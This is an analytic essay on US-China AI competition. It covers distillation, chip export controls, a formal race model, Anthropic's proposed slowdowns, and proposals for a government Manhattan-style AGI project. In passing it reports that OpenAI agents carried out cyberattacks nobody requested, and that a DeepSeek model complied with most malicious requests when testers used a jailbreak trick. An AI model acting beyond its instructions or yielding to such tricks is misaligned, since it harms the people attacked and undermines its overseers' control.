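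The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. But an American company that did this would lose its revenue, and withholding access would conflict with another of Anthropic's recommendations, that the United States should spread its AI around the world before China does. Selling American models in new markets gives more people the access they need to copy them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

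Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against distillation and against evasion of the chip controls. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028.

In the hopeful version, Washington has tightened the controls and the gap in compute is growing. American companies make another leap like Mythos Preview, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set the rules for AI. Their lead attracts talent and allies, which lengthens it. It also gives the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

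In the other version, the loopholes remain and Washington has loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in both its economy and its armed forces, and it wins customers in poorer countries with cheap models that run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres. Chinese hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere.

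Anthropic sells the models concerned and competes with Chinese companies for customers. Its proposals would hold those companies back and promote American exports. It may still be right, but its scenarios are advocacy rather than forecasts. The paper gives them no probabilities and omits cases that would count against its argument, such as a 2028 in which Washington does everything Anthropic asks and China catches up anyway. The lead at the end of 2026 was between the leads in the two scenarios, so the hopeful scenario requires it to roughly double in about a year.

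Some critics expect the export controls to backfire. A Chinese developer who cannot count on buying from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse. Those sales pay for the next generation of chips and give Chinese engineers practice in making them, while Chinese programmers learn to write software for them. Once China's industry no longer needs American chips, the United States has lost a large market and its means of pressure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attacks the thinking behind the controls and traces it partly to a belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins outright.

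Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls existed, and that the results have not threatened American leadership. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. This is decent evidence that the Chinese government would have wanted its own chips anyway, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, which might have kept buying the best chips available whatever their government wanted.

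Both sides could be right, because controls might lengthen the American lead in 2028 and shorten it in 2035. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 could sensibly accept that trade, but someone who expects the benefits of AI to arrive over decades should worry much more about the later loss.

A related worry is that scarcity will lead Chinese developers to use their resources more efficiently. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence said their leaner approach was helping them catch up quickly. By December there was less sign that they were catching up this way. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

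### Spending the lead

A lead alone does not protect anyone from an AI system that its makers cannot control. The leader has to give up some of the lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines it using a six-month delay to "cash in" part of the lead. That delay would leave a country that was two years ahead with an 18-month lead, but would put a country that was two months ahead four months behind.

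Anthropic similarly argues that, in ordinary business, close Chinese rivals put companies under pressure to release models before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that the likely alternative to an American leader is a less careful one. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, those tests concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence of who is better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

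Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalized the argument about leads and caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

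A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore overtake if

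*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or takes complete precautions if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 cuts that chance to 60 per cent.

This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead permits more caution, but caution depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so a policy that increases both by half makes the leader no more careful. Export controls may well be such a policy, since they both hold China back and anger it. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger tends to rise as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and that adding teams can increase it further.

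In the race model, Δ is the lead divided by the time that complete safety precautions would take, so applying the model to real leads requires an estimate of that time. If complete precautions would take one year, a two-month lead gives a Δ of about 0.17, and a one-year lead is enough for complete safety even between bitter enemies. If they would take five years, a one-year lead gives a Δ of only 0.2. Nobody knows how long they would take, and much of the disagreement about whether a lead would leave enough time for safety stems from that uncertainty.

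The race model also assumes that caution always slows a team down and that every team judges the risks correctly. Some safety work helps a company, because customers want reliable products. But a team that wrongly thinks its AI is safe may take too few precautions, however far ahead it is.

### The test of 2026

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development.

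Two months later one of the chief executives agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits with their governments' help, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

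At the end of November, Anthropic took some steps by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also outlined a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version.

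The six-week delay to training appears to have gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's forecasting model, and the group considers it slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

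Waiting periods do better. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter measure, a cap on the share of compute that companies may spend on making models more capable.

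| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

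The estimates are not independent of one another, and they concern a process that nobody has observed. Lifland and his colleagues also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, it makes sense that the numbers are modest, because researchers keep working during a waiting period with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on compute would deliver even the lower end of Amodei's extra year or two, and it would demand a great deal. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company starts out spending 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research.

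In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. A reader replying to StanislavKrym's post was more favourable, pointing out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which a count of days leaves out.

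The episode reveals less than it seems to about whether a leader would give up some of its lead for safety. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that measures Anthropic's loss of ground to OpenAI and Google. The American lead over China barely changes if those two companies continue at full speed. The delay was also partly meant to protect the weights from theft, so it may preserve the lead as much as it reduces it.

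Competition between American companies is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's argument. Each company cares about its lead over its closest rival, so even a two-year American lead over China would give no American company room to pause unless its domestic rivals paused too. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

### Slowing down without falling behind China

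Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible, and insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He proposes slowing down at home while making it harder for China to catch up. In September he asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of foreign data centres. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in the November essay Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that the United States is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him about this, though he thinks Anthropic's safety plans are woefully inadequate in general.

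But if American companies slowed down by a year and China did not slow at all, a lead of six to twelve months would disappear. To stay ahead, the United States would have to delay China by at least the difference between the slowdown and its lead. The present lead is therefore too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless the controls work very well or China agrees to slow down too.

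Slowing American AI development might itself slow China's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to distill and less worth stealing. The effect could be considerable, since by Anthropic's own account Chinese companies have stayed close largely by copying and by getting round the chip controls. But it lasts only while the copying continues. If Washington stops distillation and theft, China will progress more slowly but without relying on American models, so an American pause will no longer hold it back.

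Some American hawks see any slowdown as a concession. President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. Requiring tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model makes little sense when anyone can download the model. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

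The point about open models is good, because a safety regime that drives American developers out of that market would leave it to companies outside the regime. Leavy's complaint about superintelligence is weaker, because it treats arriving first as a victory even if the winner cannot control what it has built. Amodei's slowdown is meant to prevent that loss of control.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay within days. Its hostility is understandable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to deny China chips. In terms of the race model, he hopes the chip controls will increase the lead more than they increase the enmity.

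Lifland doubts that any American lead would be long enough to make the risk very small, which he thinks would take many years of slower development. He therefore thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China, and he would have American companies pause now to show that the country is serious about getting one. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

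## The government crash programme: Aschenbrenner's Project and the commission's Manhattan Project

If American companies can't slow down because they are racing one another, the government could end that race by merging them. Aschenbrenner expects it to do so by 2027 or 2028, in what he calls the Project. In November 2024 a congressional commission asked for something similar. Both describe a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The state would pay for the most powerful AI and try to get it as fast as possible. By December 2026 Washington had not publicly started such a programme, although officials had adopted much of the language.

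### What Aschenbrenner expects

In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will react to AI as it did to Covid. By his account, the mayor of New York was still telling people to go to Broadway shows in early 2020, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10 per cent of GDP. He thinks a scare could cause a similarly sudden change in the response to AI around 2026 or 2027, for example if an AI system hacked critical infrastructure by itself or Chinese spies were discovered inside an American AI company.

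The government would then take charge, though not necessarily by nationalising the AI companies. Aschenbrenner suggests that it could work with them as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers. The companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the Project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He would have the Senate confirm the officials in charge. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian products freely, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

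In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner would reply that no government has ever left so much of a weapon of mass destruction in private hands. Both could be right. The companies might keep their shareholders and customers, but officials would decide what they built, who could work on it and when to stop.

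Aschenbrenner wants the state involved mainly to prevent theft. He doubts any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and says security alone is almost enough to justify the Project. Staff would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring. They would work in the kind of sealed rooms governments use for secrets, and would have less freedom to leave. Data centres would need physical protection, which he thinks only a government can provide.

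Aschenbrenner also does not want a chief executive to control superintelligence, which would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. A chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without help from the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders, all of which have lasted for centuries. He says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. But officials might abuse the same power, which is a serious objection to any centralised project.

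Aschenbrenner's safety argument is about decisions made under pressure. He imagines a week in which tests of a new system give ambiguous results and somebody proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He thinks regulators who spend years writing standards would be useless in that week, and that companies would be under too much commercial pressure to choose well. He is not confident that a government would be competent either, and says only that the alternative is close to "praying for the best".

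His final reason for the Project is to win the race by pooling the West's researchers and chips. Allies could join through a pact like the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", though he also argues at length that the Project is the only sane option and that the government should start it early. The distinction matters to his case because, if a government takeover is inevitable, there is little point in debating whether it is desirable. He concludes that the useful questions are when it will happen and whether the people running it will be any good, and he calls almost all other work on AI governance a sideshow.

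His four reasons show that officials would have strong motives to get involved, but not that a takeover is inevitable. A government could instead impose security rules, inspect models before release, or send intelligence officers to help guard the companies' data centres. These measures are all much cheaper than merging the industry, and they leave officials someone else to blame if things go wrong.

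### What the commission asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), created in 2000, advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. Leaders of both parties choose its 12 members. It cannot spend money or give orders, and ThePrint notes its reputation for hawkish proposals. All 12 members approved the 2024 report, whose first recommendation, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The AGI it described would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence.

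The commission's recommendation included two specific measures. One was the authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies normally commit only money that Congress has already approved, often a year at a time. With multiyear authority, an agency can sign one contract for several years of purchases, and it usually owes the supplier a cancellation fee if it backs out. This matters for AI because a company won't build a power plant and a data centre for a customer that may have no budget the following year.

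The other was a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels that the US government can attach to defence orders. A supplier has to fill a DX order before any other, and has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon reserves it for a short list of programmes, including its new ballistic missile submarines. If a hospital and the AGI programme both wanted the only large transformer a manufacturer had ready, the AGI programme would get it. But the rating doesn't produce more transformers, and it doesn't bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the best AI chips.

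Beyond this the commission left nearly everything open, and it proposed no budget or timetable. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, offered faster permits for data centres as an example of how government and industry might work together. That is a sensible idea, but it is ordinary industrial policy and far smaller in ambition than the Manhattan Project.

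The commission also recommended nothing on AI safety, alignment or evaluation, although it did ask for an investigation into safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China. It therefore adopted only part of the argument for a lead: it wanted to get there first, but did not say what the winner should do about a system it could not control. Aschenbrenner wants the Project partly so that somebody can decide to use the lead to work on safety, and Hammond wanted his Manhattan Project mainly to learn how powerful models go wrong.

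### The evidence that China was racing

A crash programme makes more sense if the rival has one too. Helberg told reporters that China was racing towards AGI. The report's own summary was vaguer. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, it called the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That summary covers emerging technologies in general and doesn't address whether the Chinese government had decided to build AGI.

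Critics called the evidence that China was racing to AGI thin as soon as the commission's report came out, and they had a point. Many countries have a strong AI industry and an official plan to develop it. A state racing to AGI would presumably also do something more specific, such as set a deadline, merge its laboratories, or reserve its scarce chips for one enormous training run. The commission identified no such programme in China.

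Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". The work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He also brought up the space race and the Apollo programme.

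This is a different and better argument because it doesn't depend on a Chinese crash programme, only on the premise that whoever gets AGI first gains a large and lasting advantage. By the time of the interview, in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and its founder had said the company's aim was AGI. So it was fair to include some Chinese companies in "everyone". But one company's ambition is weak evidence of a state programme, and the premise about first movers is also in doubt. If the benefits of advanced AI come slowly, as Jackson expects, a country gains much less by hurrying.

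The commission was more candid about its reasoning a year later, when it wrote about quantum computing. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) proposes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, for computers that exploit quantum physics and might break today's encryption. For this recommendation, the commission "presumes" that China is racing to build such machines and is probably hiding its best work. Presuming the worst can be prudent, since nobody should expect good information about a secret programme. But no evidence could overturn this presumption, because published Chinese results would be taken as proof of a race, and a lack of them as proof of a secret one.

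Congress has shown some interest in better information about China's strength in AI. In August 2026, 21 months after the commission recommended a race, Senators Husted and Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official report on the subject.

### How the Manhattan Project compares

Aschenbrenner's Project would cost far more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $24 billion in today's money on Hammond's figure and took about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project. The US economy now produces about $30 trillion a year, so a trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would take about 1.1 per cent of GDP each year, nearly three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The Project would also have to pay for power, staff and other expenses.

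Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national effort could support a training run of roughly 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. It assumed spending at the peak rate of the Apollo programme, about 0.8 per cent of GDP, or $244 billion a year. That would buy the equivalent of about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027. The chips would need around 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, about what seven large nuclear reactors supply.

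Epoch's estimate describes what is physically and financially possible if nothing goes badly wrong, and it assumes that the programme uses its chips for a single training run. No company in the 1940s would have paid for an atomic bomb, but the largest American cloud companies went into 2026 planning to spend well over $500 billion that year on buildings and equipment, at least twice the yearly budget in the estimate. The government would need to bring together chips that several competing companies own and are using to serve customers, rather than find money for an industry that lacked it.

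Aschenbrenner uses the early history of the bomb to warn that officials can be slow to act. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government formed a committee. Enrico Fermi, who would build the first nuclear reactor, waited months to get $6,000 for his research. The committee then ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. If AGI were two years away and Washington moved at the same pace, the companies would build it before the Project started.

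**Secrecy.** The wartime government kept the project secret from almost all of Congress, and even from Vice President Truman. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States probably shouldn't repeat that. It would also be hard to do. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. If several hundred of the best-known AI researchers disappeared into a secure facility, foreign governments would notice within days, and they could use satellites to watch the data centres being built.

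The secrecy also failed to stop espionage, the failure that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, even though Los Alamos was a remote site with army guards and censored mail. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. To use the design, the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, whereas a spy who stole the weights of a finished AI model would give a working system to any government with enough chips to run it. The Project would therefore have to be much more secure than the Manhattan Project was, and moving everybody to the desert might not be enough.

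*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such an effort could fail, raises a problem that the Manhattan Project did not face. China has access to the supply chains for American data centre parts, so a project built with them might contain Chinese surveillance or sabotage equipment from the start. Making the parts at home would take years, so a government in a hurry would have to either delay the project or use hardware it doesn't trust.

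The scientists at Los Alamos believed they were racing Germany. The German army had given up on a bomb for that war in 1942, and by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that there was no German bomb to fear. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. A programme that starts because of a rival may well continue after the rival has dropped out. The commission should have found this the most uncomfortable part of the comparison, given how little it knew about China's intentions. This doesn't show that the Manhattan Project was a mistake, because nobody in 1942 could be sure what Germany was doing.

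An atomic bomb does one thing, and the Manhattan Project's physicists could work out beforehand roughly what that would be. Everyone could tell when the project had succeeded. AGI has no agreed definition and no single test, so a programme to "acquire" it has no clear end and might continue into superintelligence without anybody having decided that it should. The head of an AGI programme would have to protect the product from the enemy, as General Groves did when he ran the Manhattan Project, and also make sure that it did not act against its makers.

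### One project or several

A merger would give the biggest training runs more compute, but perhaps no more than they would gain within a year anyway. Suppose five companies have equal shares of the country's AI chips. Merging them would let one run use five times as much compute. Hogarth's figure for the growth of training compute, a hundred-million-fold in ten years, is about 6.3-fold a year. At that rate, each company would reach a fivefold increase by itself in ten or eleven months. The merger would bring larger models forward by that much, once, and a six-month reorganisation would use up more than half of the gain. The gain would be larger if growth slowed: if training compute only doubled each year, a fivefold jump would bring larger models forward by about 28 months.

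The better argument for merging concerns safety, since a single project would have only China to worry about.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can show how much merging the American companies might help. In that model, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If, as before, complete precautions would take a year, and the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival, its lead is 0.17. With a low enmity of 0.3 between the companies, the leader's safety level is about 0.56. If China is nine months behind, with an enmity of 1, that rivalry alone would allow a safety level of 0.75. Merging the American companies would then remove the tighter limit and cut the chance of disaster from about 44 per cent to 25 per cent.

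But if China is only six months behind, the Chinese rivalry permits a safety level of just 0.5. China was then already the tighter limit, so merging the American companies changes nothing. The numbers are invented, but in general a merger allows more caution only when domestic competition is what prevents it. The lead over China in late 2026 was somewhere between six months and a year, so a merger might or might not help. The calculation also assumes that China behaves as before. If the announcement of an American Manhattan Project made Beijing more hostile, or persuaded it to start its own, the merger could leave everybody worse off.

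Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought came down tentatively against a single project in a 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They were surest that it would concentrate power, which they thought bad. They found the effect on racing unclear, because a merger ends one race and may intensify another. They also found the effect on security unclear, because a single project has fewer places to guard and a government to guard them, but is a more tempting target, and foreign intelligence services would know exactly where to look.

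Their uncertainty about security seems about right for the start of the project, when a new organisation is hiring and moving people in a hurry. After a few years, a well-run government site would probably be safer than five companies that each have to keep customers happy and employees from resigning. But Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to last only a year or two, so security at the start may matter most.

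One organisation can back several methods at once, which weakens the common objection that a single project would lose the better ideas competition produces. The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't know which way of enriching uranium would work, so they built plants for three of them, and they made plutonium as well. A more serious worry is that a single project would miss its own mistakes. With several companies, an outside researcher can compare their models, and one company can notice a danger that another has missed. In a single secret project everybody uses the same tests, so a flaw in the tests may go unnoticed until it is too late to fix.

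*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a government that has already put all AGI development under its direct control. It warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. This is a useful correction to Aschenbrenner, who compares a reasonably serious government with reckless start-ups, when a fair comparison would also include a reckless government. Somebody in the project would need the power to stop a training run, and that person should not report to whoever has orders to win the race. The commission's proposal did not provide for such a person.

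### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

None of the public measures that followed is a crash programme for AGI, although some of the names suggest otherwise.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest to these proposals in its rhetoric. The order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a programme in which the Department of Energy connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-run experiments. The programme is meant to speed up research in other sciences, not to build AGI or merge the companies that might build it.

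In June 2026 the administration acted as a customer of the leading AI companies and, to a limited extent, as their inspector. A presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster by adapting the best commercial and open-source systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A separate order expanded federal oversight of advanced models, with an emphasis on cyberattacks. It asked for a month's access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

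The order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", changed the US government's vocabulary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", but that the legal definition stays the same for now. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Official American usage may now apply the term even to a spam filter, so official statements about leading the world in super intelligence are not statements about superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

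On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. Its tasks under the charter include planning against AI-enabled threats and preventing overregulation.

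This task force coordinates departments and writes a report. It has no laboratory, and nobody has announced a budget for training models. The week before, Trump had hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the accord would in effect have the industry police itself. That is nearly the reverse of the Project, in which the state takes charge because it doesn't trust the companies to be in charge.

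Clayton does share the commission's view of the race. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. The administration has therefore accepted the argument for being first while leaving the work, the funding and most of the safety decisions to private companies. By the reasoning in Aschenbrenner's chapter, this is the worst combination available, because the race has no central security and nobody can use the lead to slow down for safety. It might still relieve people who fear a government monopoly on superintelligence more than a careless company.

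The commission's 2025 report highlights ten recommendations. In the nine it published in full, the commission did not propose an AGI programme again. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes one. On AI, the published recommendations focus on chips. The commission wanted tracking technology on the most advanced chips and a rule that foreigners may only rent them through the cloud, where an American supplier can check who the customer is.

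USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) helps explain the change. It keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on China's factories. Open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI widely without the best chips, and each factory that does so produces data for improving the next system. On this account, the United States could limit China's training compute and still lose ground in the physical economy. If that is right, a sprint to AGI would not settle the contest, and the commission's own staff have supplied one of the better arguments against its proposal for a Manhattan Project.

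Kuiken, by then the vice chair, also seems to have changed his priorities. In August 2026 he told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, and the Chinese news site 观察者网 repeated his remarks in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). He wanted the government to study how to treat data as an economic asset.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights proposals that are again mostly defensive, unlike the commission's earlier proposal that the government build AGI. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent safety assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone could use them in critical infrastructure or for other sensitive purposes. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify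 that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.

The Manhattan Project was secret, and a secret AI programme remains possible, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be very hard to hide for long. It would need a large share of the world's best chips and the cooperation of companies whose investors read their accounts closely.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of the Project has until 2028 to come true. One of the scares he thought might trigger it has arguably already happened, since OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026 that nobody had ordered. The US government responded with a new name for the technology, a voluntary accord and a task force. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be late and clumsy at first, so this response might be an early stage of the Project, but it is also what one would expect if the Project were never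 going to happen.

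## The settlement the leading democracies would offer

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want a coalition that won the AI race to offer other countries a bargain. Those countries would give up the means to challenge the coalition and, in return, share in the benefits of its AI. The two men hope the bargain would turn a military advantage, which may be temporary, into a lasting peace.

### Amodei's entente strategy

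Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poor countries. He is less hopeful about peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict and looks especially useful for propaganda and surveillance, so he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself.

The entente strategy is his "current guess" at how democracies could gain the advantage. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Each country that joined would leave the remaining adversaries more isolated. Eventually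 they too would do better to stop competing, because they would receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, in which democracies keep the upper hand for good, though he admits this would be very difficult. He also recalls that American policymakers expected free trade, which offered China benefits without a threat, to make the country more liberal, and that it did not.

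The coalition's offer is worth accepting only if a country can't get the same benefits elsewhere. If China's AI were nine months behind, a government that disliked the coalition's terms could wait and get something similar from China, perhaps for free if the model were open-weight. The coalition could demand major political concessions only for things that China could not supply for years. A short lead therefore weakens the offer as well as the threat.

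Rulers and their citizens may also want different things. Amodei thinks democracies with superior AI could win the information war by providing information channels and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everybody carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević. That might be very good for the people of an autocracy, but the autocrat decides whether to accept the bargain, and he would be giving up his own AI programme to a coalition that meant to help his opponents. Aschenbrenner avoids this difficulty by having the coalition promise not to interfere, but that would leave dictators in power.

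Amodei took the word "entente" from RAND, and says in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper setting out roughly the same strategy. Two months later RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-authored the "democratic advantage" paper with Zelikow and others, though it is unclear whether this was the paper Amodei meant. RAND has not used the word consistently. In its exercise *Infinite Potential*, the participants most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an "entente", which sounds like an understanding with China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, propose a strategy that explicitly does not aim to win the race. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call Amodei's plan "hegemony" or "crush China".

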